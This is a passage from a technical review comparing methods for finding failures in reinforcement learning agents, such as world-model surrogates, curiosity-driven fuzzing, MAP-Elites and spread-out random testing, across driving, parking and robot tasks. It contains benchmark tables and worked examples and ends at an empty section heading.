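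The same lack of training explains why the weights matter. In the worked example, the average, highest and last failure predictions are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 in both imagined episodes, although the first episode is eight times as likely to end beside the parked car. Scoring by the highest prediction does especially badly in Parking, probably because a single stray high prediction at an untrained step can put a safe layout at the top of the ranking.

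### How accurate the episodes are

Xu and colleagues also compared imagined episodes with real ones.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the agent's actions explained ($R^2$) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Position error after 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Position error of the average training episode | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation between imagined and real episode lengths | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

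Errors are in standard deviations, and "position" covers the whole predicted state. The model does far better than assuming that nothing changes after the start, which gives errors of 1.29, 1.96 and 1.03. But in Humanoid and DonkeyCar, its error is less than 10% below the error from predicting the average training episode for every configuration. After 30 steps, the model predicts where the DonkeyCar is only slightly better than a guess made without seeing the track.

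Even so, predicting the whole episode seems to help most in DonkeyCar. The model predicts which episodes will be long or short much better than it predicts the car's exact state, and this may be enough to identify the tracks that cause trouble. Part of the correlation between predicted and actual episode length could simply reflect the length of the track, however. In Humanoid, nearly all episodes have the same length, so there is little variation to predict.

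In DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed, which lowers the track's score. This is harmless as long as riskier tracks still rank first, since ranking and hill climbing use only the order of the scores. *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* (2012) makes the same point about evolutionary algorithms that only compare candidates with each other. Similarly, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video generation model predicted success rates that were too low for eight versions of a robot policy but ranked the eight accurately.

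But a hill climber has to rank near-identical neighbours correctly, which AUPRC doesn't measure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in seven world models that generate video for robot policies. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's real success rate differed sharply between the two, and ran the policy in both scenes inside each model. The best models got the direction of the change right about 69% of the time when an object had moved, 59% when it had turned and 76% when it had changed size. Repeated runs in the original simulator agreed at least 95% of the time. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an increase.

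In 95% of the comparisons, the models also underestimated the size of the change. Underestimating the size wouldn't matter to a hill climber, but predicting the wrong direction would send it away from the failure. These models are very different from DreamTest, which doesn't generate video, and Xu and colleagues don't report a similar test on neighbouring configurations. DreamTest did guide a hill climber well in Parking, which suggests that it ranks neighbouring configurations well enough there.

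Xu and colleagues also want to turn imagined episodes into readable failure reports. This would need more than a correct ranking, because the imagined crash would have to happen the same way as the real one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. It failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of real runs and while placing it in 16%. One world model predicted 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong skill. The real policy chose the actions in these tests, so replacing DreamTest's imitation of the agent with the real one might not be enough to make such reports reliable.

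### When a better ranking found fewer failures

DreamTest ranks DonkeyCar failures far better than the other models, but when a group of ten DreamTest models guided the genetic algorithm, the search found few new ones. The search starts from recorded failures. Of the 50 tracks it proposed per run, an average of 36.8 made the agent fail, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of recorded failures. That left 3.8 new failures, compared with 12.2 when the same models ranked random tracks.

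Xu and colleagues offer what they call one plausible explanation. DreamTest may identify the dangerous region around a recorded failure so precisely that the genetic algorithm stays there and keeps reproducing the same crash. A less accurate model gives noisier scores, which may help the search drift away and find other crashes. They did not test this, and their other results support it only in part:

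| Model | AUPRC in DonkeyCar, single model | New failures, genetic algorithm with ten models |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.422 | 3.8 |
| Polynomial | 0.304 | 1.6 |
| Kriging | 0.247 | 1.5 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.236 | 0.9 |
| Classifier | 0.235 | 5.5 |
| Regressor | 0.204 | 6.7 |

The two least accurate models found the most new failures, as the explanation predicts. But the other three were also less accurate than DreamTest, and they found fewer new failures than it did. None of the differences from DreamTest was significant. With single models instead of groups of ten, DreamTest found 5.6 new failures and the classifier only 0.4.

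Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, tested how a surrogate's accuracy affects search on six mathematical functions. Their surrogate compares two candidates and gives the wrong answer with a chosen probability. In the strategy most like DreamTest's, the search relies on the surrogate alone for 30 generations and then evaluates the winner. With 30 parameters, a perfect surrogate gave the best result on one function, and a surrogate that was right 80% or 90% of the time did best on the other five. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that errors can help by keeping the population varied, but above 80% accuracy most of the differences were not significant. Their surrogate also makes new random errors in every comparison, while a trained model repeats the same errors, which are less likely to help a search escape a local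 optimum.

The many exact copies may have a simpler explanation. The recorded failures are in the starting population, and the model has trained on many of them, so it probably gives them very high scores. If no altered track scores higher, the algorithm returns the original. A tester could check this by excluding recorded tracks from the results. But the search might then return the same track with one curve changed by a fraction of a degree, which would count as a new failure even if the car left the road at the same bend.

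## Objectives that reward different kinds of failure

Failures that count as new can still be nearly identical, because Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if every number matches to four decimal places. When DreamTest guided the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar, it found 3.8 new failures per run, which fell into an average of 1.1 behavioural clusters. When it ranked random tracks instead, it found 12.2 new failures per run, which fell into an average of 4.8 clusters.

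This repetition follows from the objective. Suppose a parking agent fails in two regions of the test space, and a model's scores peak at 0.95 in the first and 0.90 in the second. A search that maximises the score should end in the first region, so a tester who runs it 50 times gets 50 versions of the same failure. A better optimiser makes the problem worse because it is less likely to get stuck in the second region. The search can keep finding different failures only if the objective changes during testing, so that a configuration scores lower once the search has found a similar one.

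### What makes a failure new

A failure can be new in its input, its behaviour or its cause. Its input is new if the configuration differs from earlier ones, which a tester can measure without running the agent. Its behaviour is new if the episode unfolds differently, which a tester can measure only by running the agent or predicting how the run would go. Its cause is new if it comes from a different fault in the policy. Developers care most about causes, because one repair can remove every failure that shares a cause.

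Two different configurations can make a policy fail for the same reason. Suppose a DonkeyCar agent never slows down for sharp right bends. One track has such a bend near the start, and another has it just before the finish, after several gentle left curves. Almost all of the 24 numbers that describe the tracks differ, but the car leaves both roads because it takes the sharp right bend too fast.

Clustering the episodes might not group failures by cause. Xu and colleagues record the car's distance from the centre of the road at every step, pad the shorter recordings with zeros, and compare the recordings step by step. A crash at step 40 and the same crash at step 300 look very different when compared this way, so they could end up in separate clusters. Conversely, if one car misreads a shadow and another is going too fast, but both leave the road along the same path, they would probably share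 a cluster.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that new configurations and behavioural clusters are only proxies for distinct faults. A more direct check would be to retrain the agent on one failure and see which others disappear, although retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

### Curiosity about unfamiliar states

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present CureFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for unfamiliar behaviour. It uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The first, the target $T$, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor $P$, learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the fuzzer has seen. The curiosity of a state $s$ is the predictor's error:

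$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is arbitrary, but the predictor can match it only on states similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. For example, after many episodes on straight roads, the error might be 0.02 on another straight road and 0.9 at a roundabout.

An episode's curiosity is the average error over its states, which can hide a brief surprise. If 10 of 200 states have an error of 0.9 and the rest have 0.02, the average is 0.064. An episode that is slightly unfamiliar throughout, with an error of 0.1 at every step, scores higher.

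CureFuzz also looks for low returns and for starts where a small change has a large effect. It picks a start for alteration with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma q$$

where $r$ is the return, $i$ is the curiosity, and $q$ is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. If the agent passes from the altered start, CureFuzz adds that start to its pool when the curiosity exceeds a threshold or the return is lower than the parent's.

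The constants strongly affect how much curiosity counts. Lin and colleagues found that the settings in the published code differ from the paper's formulas. They set $\alpha$ to 5, $\beta$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 1, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. In the formula above, these values would make a drop in return from 0.9 to 0.2 worth 0.36, and a rise in curiosity from 0 to 1 worth only 0.01. Unless the prediction errors were large, curiosity would then affect the search mainly by influencing which starts enter the pool.

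He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for 12 hours on five systems, five times each, and also tested a version without curiosity. To count distinct crashes, they divided every dimension of the state space into 100 intervals and counted the grid cells that contained a crash. The table lists the number of crashes first and the number of cells second. The diffusion method, a rival approach, generates tests with a learned model.

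| System | MDPFuzz | Diffusion method | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning driver | 120 / 30 | 158 / 21 | 295 / 89 | 46 / 27 |
| CARLA, driver trained by imitation | 86 / 22 | 113 / 23 | 181 / 60 | 53 / 24 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 / 9 | 138 / 7 | 268 / 17 | 46 / 8 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 / 52 | 185 / 185 | 85 / 85 | 29 / 29 |
| Two-legged walker (crashes only) | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

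Curiosity increased the number of crashes on every system, and more than sixfold for the reinforcement learning driver. It adds at most about a hundredth of a second per test, so unlike MDPFuzz's coverage measure, it hardly reduces the number of tests that can be run. Many crashes were still repeats. In ACAS Xu, 268 crashes occupied only 17 cells.

CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz is less certain than the effect of curiosity, because He and colleagues used Pang and colleagues' original MDPFuzz code, in which the replication study found serious faults. They also did not compare CureFuzz with random testing.

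After the ACAS Xu networks were fine-tuned on the correct actions for the crashes that CureFuzz had found, a second run of CureFuzz found 73% fewer crashes. This shows that the crashes were useful for repair, but it doesn't show how many causes they had, because the networks were trained on all of them together.

### Generating tests with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise a little at a time, turning random noise into examples that resemble its training data. Kang and colleagues describe a testing method by Li and colleagues in which such a model learns what ordinary test inputs look like and then generates inputs that deviate from them. According to *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024), the method keeps fine-tuning the model during testing, which changes which inputs count as ordinary.

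He et al. object that this method measures novelty only by an episode's final state. A robot that stumbles for a long time before falling forwards may end up in the same position as one that falls forwards at once, in which case the method cannot distinguish the two falls.

In cooperative navigation, where three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the diffusion method found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz. Most of the diffusion method's crashes started with agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. The grid count didn't reflect this difference in spread because the cells were so small that nearly every crash fell in a separate cell.

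The preference for edges may be partly a side effect of how the method handles invalid tests. When Lin and colleagues ran it on other tasks, the model failed to converge in training and generated starts outside the permitted range. They used a fix proposed by Li and colleagues, which moves each invalid start onto the boundary. This puts many tests at the edges whether or not the agent is more likely to fail there. In MountainCar, where the failures were in the interior, the method found a failure in only one of 20 attempts of up to 100,000 tests each.

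### Stopping familiar episodes early

SeqDivFuzz, which Kang and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, also looks for unfamiliar behaviour, but does so to save simulator time. While an episode is running, it estimates whether the sequence of states will differ from earlier sequences, and stops the episode if not.

Suppose episodes last 200 steps and the method stops 80% of them after 50. The average episode then takes 80 steps, so the same simulator time covers 2.5 times as many tests. If the method stopped passing and failing episodes equally often, it would finish only 20% of the failures and find half as many as it would without early stopping. To find more failures than it would without early stopping, it has to let more than 40% of failing episodes run to the end.

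How well SeqDivFuzz finds failures depends on how early they become visible. Suppose a walking robot first stumbles at step 120. If the first 50 steps look like normal walking, SeqDivFuzz could stop the run before the stumble, and the tester would never know whether the robot would have fallen. The method suits tasks where different failures start differently, or where the tester already has plenty of familiar failures. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it did especially well on the variety of crashes.

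### The worst case for each kind of behaviour

Unlike curiosity, which spreads a search over everything unfamiliar, quality-diversity search lets the tester choose which differences matter. It then looks for the worst case within each kind of behaviour. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), from the group that replicated MDPFuzz, applies this idea to reinforcement learning agents.

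They describe each episode by two numbers. For Lunar Lander, these are the ship's horizontal position and its vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The two numbers place the episode in one cell of a 50-by-50 grid. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then works as follows:

1. It runs the agent from 1,000 random starts and puts each start in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
2. If two starts fall into the same cell, it keeps only the one with the lower return.
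3. It picks stored starts, alters them slightly, runs the agent on them, and applies the same rule to the results.

Suppose the cell for fast landings on the far left holds a start with a return of 40. If a new start leads to a similar landing with a return of 10, it replaces the old one. Another new start leads to a gentle landing on the right, with a return of 220. If the cell for that kind of landing is empty, the algorithm keeps the start even though the agent was in no danger, because altering it may lead to a worse landing nearby. A start can only replace another in the same cell, so one severe failure can't dominate the search.

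A related algorithm, Novelty Search, looks only for new behaviour, without using the return. Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. The table compares the number of failures each method found with the number found by random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
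| Two-legged walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. In Lunar Lander, its failures also filled 189% more cells. But on the other two tasks, neither algorithm's failures filled significantly more cells than random testing's, so the extra failures there were mostly of kinds that random testing also found.

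Even in Lunar Lander, the cells may make the failures look more varied than they were. The final states of the failing episodes were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the ship first touched down in many different places but then hit the same edge of the landscape. If so, failures from different cells may have had the same cause.

The result also depends on which two numbers the tester picks to describe behaviour. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs for the walker, including the robot's progress and body angle. Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with the best pair and about 20% fewer with the worst. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more than random testing. Its results varied much less because the return still guided its search when the pair described behaviour poorly.

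Varied behaviours can come from similar inputs. Lin and colleagues measured how widely each method spread its starting conditions and found that MAP-Elites concentrated on small regions. In Cart-Pole, once it had found failures, it kept altering them and missed another group of failures, in which the cart started at the left edge with no velocity. MAP-Elites may be capable of better results than these, since they had to adapt its settings for Cart-Pole from those for Taxi.

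### Trading predicted failure against distance

CureFuzz and MAP-Elites have to run the agent before they can measure behaviour. Indago-Nexus, by Bartlett and colleagues, measures the variety of inputs instead, so it can search without the simulator. It keeps Indago's failure classifier and adds a second objective:

$$\max\ s(e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\ \mathrm{Div}(e, E_{sel})$$

Here $s(e)$ is the predicted failure probability of configuration $e$, and $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how far $e$ is from the archive $E_{sel}$ of tests already selected. Bartlett and colleagues leave further objectives, such as the resources needed to run a test, for future work.

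Suppose the search is comparing four Parking layouts:

| Layout | Predicted failure | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 6 |
| C | 0.40 | 7 |
| D | 0.80 | 5 |

B is better than D on both objectives, so D is eliminated. None of the other three is better than another on both, so they form a Pareto front. The search can choose either the point with the highest predicted failure, which is A, or the knee point, where the trade-off is best. Moving from A to B lowers predicted failure by 0.10 and adds 5 units of distance, while moving from B to C lowers it by 0.45 and adds only 1, so the knee point is B. The search adds B to the archive and starts again from recorded failures, and layouts close to B now score lower on distance.

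Bartlett and colleagues tried two measures of distance. One groups the archived tests into clusters and takes the distance to the nearest cluster centre. The other is the average distance to all archived tests, which doesn't always penalise a repeat. Suppose tests have a single parameter and the archive contains tests at 0 and 10. A new test at 5 has an average distance of 5, but so does an exact copy of the test at 0, because it is 0 from one test and 10 from the other. The distance to the nearest archived test would always penalise a repeat.

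The table compares Indago-Nexus, using the average distance and the knee point, with Indago's genetic algorithm. Each method ran 50 times, and the table gives the medians. "Kinds" are clusters of similar trajectories.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure, Indago | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Kinds of failure, Indago-Nexus | 7 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Entropy of failing trajectories, Indago | 49% | 0% | 34% |
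| Entropy of failing trajectories, Indago-Nexus | 62% | 0% | 72% |
| Entropy of failing configurations, Indago | 0% | 29% | 62% |
| Entropy of failing configurations, Indago-Nexus | 64% | 0% | 57% |

In Parking, Indago-Nexus found fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5), but they covered more kinds, which is the intended trade-off. A developer who wants to repair the agent would probably prefer the smaller set.

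The DonkeyCar result is harder to attribute to the second objective. Indago-Nexus found 83% more kinds of failure than Indago, although its failing tracks were no more varied. Versions that picked the candidate with the highest predicted failure from the Pareto front found a median of 6 kinds, at least as many as versions that picked the knee point. In Parking, the knee point was clearly better, with 7 kinds compared with 3 or 4. The DonkeyCar counts also varied widely between runs, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6.

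Bartlett and colleagues report that Indago-Nexus also found its first failure sooner, by 18% in Parking and 67% in DonkeyCar. These figures need caution because some DonkeyCar versions ran on considerably faster hardware. Also, Indago's median time was about 150.5 seconds in both Parking and Humanoid and hardly varied between runs, although failures were much rarer in Humanoid. This looks more like a fixed time limit than the time the search took to find a failure.

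When Xu and colleagues tested Indago-Nexus in Parking, it found an average of 5.7 new failures in 50 tests. Indago's genetic algorithm with a single classifier found 5.4, so adding the second objective made little difference to the number of new failures.

### Spreading tests without estimating failure

Prior Random Testing (PRT), by Lin and colleagues, places each test far from the previous ones, without using a failure score, a return or any other result from earlier episodes. It assumes that failures form connected regions, so if a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, and a distant test is a better choice.

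Finding the point furthest from all earlier tests is hard to compute when there are many parameters, but easy for one. Suppose a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The best point between two tests is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest tests. The upper edge, 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so PRT chooses a value close to 1. With several parameters, PRT first sets the parameter with the widest gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests close to that value and looks for the widest gap in the remaining parameters.

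This procedure favours edges, because a point at an edge has a neighbour on only one side. Lin and colleagues make use of this bias, arguing that the extremes of a task, such as a pole that starts with a large tilt, are often the hardest. If a tester expects the middle to be harder, PRT can remap the values so that 0 and 1 become 0.5 and values near 0.5 move to the edges.

Lin and colleagues tested four agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

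| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Diffusion method | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed the fewest tests on three of the four tasks. In Cart-Pole, every passing episode has the same return, so methods that search for low returns get no guidance from those episodes, and all four competing methods did worse than random testing. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts near the centre have low returns, which can lead a search away from the failures at the edge. In Humanoid, PRT's leads over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites were not statistically significant.

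In MountainCar, PRT did worse than MDPFuzz because Lin and colleagues guessed slightly wrong about where to direct it. They chose the middle of the range, around a position of −0.5, but the failures were near −0.3. The failures were surrounded by starts with low returns, which led MDPFuzz to them. However, the table doesn't count the 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz had to learn from in advance. At MountainCar's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have about a 67% chance of including a failure, so a tester who had to run them would often find one before MDPFuzz started.

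Most of PRT's advantage over random testing in Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander must come from favoring edges rather than from spreading the tests evenly. PRT needed slightly more than an eighth as many tests as random testing there, while an even sweep in the earlier one-parameter example needed about half as many.

That preference should help less when there are many parameters. If "near an edge" means the outer 5% at either end of a range, about 19% of random tests with two parameters have at least one parameter near an edge. With Humanoid's 47 parameters, over 99% do. Random testing therefore already tries many edge values, though rarely in all parameters at once. This may be one reason PRT's advantage over random testing was only 2.4-fold in Humanoid.

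The tester also chooses where the edges lie. In Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues allowed initial forces of up to 1,500 in each direction, while Mazouni and colleagues stopped at 1,000. A wider range makes the edges harder and favours a method that searches them first. Lin and colleagues did verify that other agents could pass the tests that theirs failed.

For some parameters, the edge of the range isn't an extreme condition. In Parking, headings of 0.0 and 1.0 point in the same direction, and slots 1 and 20 are just the ends of a numbered list. If the agent fails when it starts facing away from its slot, at a heading of 0.5, a preference for edges delays finding that failure. PRT also works on a simple box of values, which causes a different problem in DonkeyCar. Lin and colleagues suggest discarding invalid points when the test space has a more complex shape, but most random tracks are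 invalid, so PRT would probably have to discard most of its proposals.

### When novelty helps a search

Novelty is most useful when the score doesn't guide the search or keeps leading it to the same place. Mazouni and colleagues cite the first as their reason for trying Novelty Search. The second applies to the parking agent with two failure regions. Once the search has found failures in the region that scores 0.95, a penalty for repeats can make the region that scores 0.90 the better choice. Novelty can also correct for a model's errors, because a search that has to keep moving can't use its whole budget on a region that the model wrongly predicts is dangerous.

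The main objection to rewarding novelty is that an unfamiliar test may not be dangerous. An agent might park safely from every corner of an empty car park, taking a new path each time. A search for new behaviour would reward all of these paths, although none brings the agent closer to a collision. This can make the search less effective than random testing, as in Taxi, where Novelty Search found 23% fewer failures.

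With many parameters, a search can also keep finding new inputs almost indefinitely, and distance becomes less useful for choosing between them. If two tests each have one random parameter between 0 and 1, the distance between them has a standard deviation of 71% of its average. With 47 parameters, this falls to about 9%. Nearly all random Humanoid poses are therefore about equally far apart, so choosing the most distant one changes little. Measuring distance with two well-chosen numbers that describe behaviour avoids this problem, but the search then depends on the tester's choice, as the walker experiment showed.

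The evidence is better for novelty combined with a failure score than for novelty alone. MAP-Elites, which uses both, was steadier than Novelty Search, and CureFuzz also keeps the return in its formula. A tester who combines them must still decide which earlier tests a new one should differ from. Indago-Nexus compares each candidate with every test it has selected, before those tests are run to see whether the agent fails. A tester who runs each test as soon as it is selected could instead measure distance from confirmed failures only. The search would then avoid repeating a known crash but could still try tests close to a near miss, where a small change might cause a failure.

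## How many failures each design finds for its cost

Two published comparisons of these designs seem to contradict each other. MDPFuzz finds more failures than any other method in one and hardly any in the other. The two studies limit different resources and count different things, so their results must be converted before they can be compared.

### Five measures that can disagree

Failures per simulator run, or the hit rate, is the share of executed tests that fail. It suits testing where the runs use most of the resources, such as trials with a physical robot. Failures per hour also includes the time a method spends choosing its tests. The number of runs needed to find the first failure matters most to a team that would stop a release after one failure. The count of novel failures excludes configurations already recorded as failing in the training log, and the count of behavioural clusters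 treats each group of similar failing episodes as one.

Suppose a guided search runs 50 tests in an hour, and 15 fail. Ten of these repeat failures already recorded, and the other five are all the same kind of crash. In the same hour, random testing runs 3,000 tests and finds 30 failures of six kinds.

| | Guided search | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 runs | 30 | 1 |
| Failures per hour | 15 | 30 |
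| Average runs to the first failure | about 3 | 100 |
| Novel failures per hour | 5 | 30 |
| Behavioural clusters among novel failures | 1 | 6 |

The guided search is far better per run and worse on everything else that a developer might care about.

In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz needed fewer tests to find a failure than their own method, PRT (an average of 96 against 444), but took more time (4.7 seconds against 2.2). A MountainCar episode takes about 5 milliseconds to simulate, so MDPFuzz spent most of its time on its own calculations. MDPFuzz would also have been faster than PRT if each episode had taken longer than about 12 milliseconds, not counting the 2,000 tests it ran in preparation. In Humanoid, MDPFuzz's coverage measure took about 553 seconds per test. Preparing 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the measure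 off.

None of the five measures counts faults. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012), a study of ordinary software, points out that automated testing finds failures, and that counting faults requires a rule for deciding when two failures have the same cause.

### Counting known failures again

A search that starts from recorded failures can return one of them unchanged. If the agent still fails on it, a raw count of failures goes up by one, but the developers learn only that training didn't fix an old problem.

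About 38% of the failures recorded in the training logs for Parking, 40% for Humanoid and 62% for DonkeyCar still made the finished agent fail when rerun. Replaying 50 of them in each environment should therefore produce about 19, 20 and 31 failures without any search. The best search tested by Xu and colleagues found 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in 50 runs.

Xu and colleagues count only novel failures, so pure replay scores zero, and only 3.8 of the 36.8 failures that DreamTest's genetic search finds in DonkeyCar count. Biagiola and Tonella count every failure, so their results for searches that start from recorded failures are not comparable with these.

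The novelty rule compares each test with the log but not with the other 49 tests, so if a search proposes the same new layout twice, the layout could be counted twice.

### What 50 simulator runs found

Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of novel failures for the best method in each group.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
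|---|---|---|---|
| Best search with DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best search with another surrogate model | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best method in the "non-surrogate" group | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

DreamTest led the best other surrogate by 29% in Parking (p = 0.019), 22% in Humanoid (p = 0.10) and 79% in DonkeyCar (p = 0.005). Only the Humanoid lead was not statistically significant.

The name of the last group is misleading for Parking, because the 5.7 there comes from Indago-Nexus, which Bartlett and colleagues explain uses Indago's surrogate to predict failures. Among the methods that don't use a surrogate, the best in Parking was MDPFuzz without its coverage measure, which found 0.7, while random testing found 0.5. DreamTest therefore found about 20 times as many failures there as the best surrogate-free method, rather than the 2.5 times you would calculate from the 5.7.

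The top row also combines different searches. Hill climbing was DreamTest's best search in Parking, and ranking had the highest average in the other two tasks. A tester wouldn't know this in advance.

| Search with ten DreamTest models | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

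A tester who used hill climbing in every task would have found 4.7 new failures in DonkeyCar, about as many as with Indago's classifier (4.6). In Parking and DonkeyCar, the choice of search mattered more than the choice between DreamTest and its closest rival. Ranking is the safest choice for DreamTest, because with ranking it found more failures than any other group of ten models in all three tasks.

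Using ten models instead of one also accounts for part of these totals. With a single model, DreamTest's best searches found 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 new failures, compared with 5.4, 11.7 and 6.3 for the best single-model alternatives. Using ten models added about four failures in Parking and nine in Humanoid, but took ten times as much training.

DreamTest needed a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs to confirm its first failure, depending on the task and the search. The other surrogates needed 1 to 48, and some combinations found no failures in 50 runs. Random testing in Parking needs about 70 runs on average.

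Xu and colleagues also divided all the failures into behavioural clusters, varying the number from 2 to 40, and counted how many clusters each method covered. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every setting in Parking and Humanoid. In DonkeyCar, several other models covered more when the clusters were few and broad, and DreamTest led when they were many and narrow. Narrow clusters favour whichever method has the most failures, since in the extreme case every failure has its own cluster. DreamTest's lead with narrow clusters therefore partly reflects its lead in the number of failures.

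### What 12 hours found

Kang and colleagues limited testing time instead of the number of runs. They gave five methods and random testing 12 hours each on MountainCar, the two-legged walking task BipedalWalker, and CARLA, and repeated this five times. The agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random tests, respectively.

A crash counted only if a second, more reliable policy passed the same test. The second policies failed none of the random tests in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% of those in CARLA. This check removes impossible tests, but also solvable ones that both policies fail.

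The table shows the results for BipedalWalker. Quality-diversity search is the approach behind MAP-Elites and Novelty Search.

| Method | Tests run | Crashes | Hit rate | Behavioural clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 15.8 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 16.4 |
| Diffusion method | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% | 2.0 |
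| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 2.0 |

Quality-diversity search had the highest hit rate, about three times that of random testing. But random testing ran more than three times as many tests, so it found slightly more crashes. MDPFuzz had a lower hit rate than quality-diversity search, but it was nearly as fast as random testing and found 49% more crashes.

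The methods would have ranked differently in a shorter session. Kang and colleagues also report the area under each method's curve of crashes against time, which is larger when crashes come early. The area for random testing is about 48,400, almost exactly what a steady rate over 12 hours would give. Quality-diversity search ended with fewer crashes but has a larger area, about 54,300, so it must have been ahead of random testing for part of the session before its rate dropped.

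CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did not use the full 12 hours because both drop each starting point after a while and eventually run out. On BipedalWalker, both finished within eight hours. CureFuzz had 1,000 starting points and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repetition, which suggests that it can find at most one crash from each starting point. If so, its total mostly reflects how many starting points it received.

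In MountainCar, MDPFuzz found 5,861 crashes and random testing 5,731, a lead of only 2%. CARLA is much slower, at about 18 seconds per test, and there guidance made more difference:

| Method in CARLA | Crashes | Hit rate | Behavioural clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| Diffusion method | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
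| CureFuzz | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash, while SeqDivFuzz found the second-most kinds despite finding the fewest crashes. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's total between repetitions was 55% of the average. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's lead over every other method was significant, but this probably depends on combining the three tasks, because the two-sided test they used can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five paired repetitions.

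The number of crashes a method found was also a poor guide to how useful they were for repair. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes, using the same amount of crash data each time, and then ran all six methods again. After fine-tuning on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found only 85 in that experiment, every method found 2% to 80% fewer crashes than before. Fine-tuning on CureFuzz's 804 crashes made the agent worse in some respects, and random testing then found 48% more crashes than before. However, the agent fine-tuned on SeqDivFuzz's crashes failed in 1.6% of the 1,000 random tests, the same as before, so the improvement didn't extend to ordinary conditions.

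Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting points. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest combining a fast method such as MDPFuzz with one that looks for variety.

### Why MDPFuzz leads in one study and not in the other

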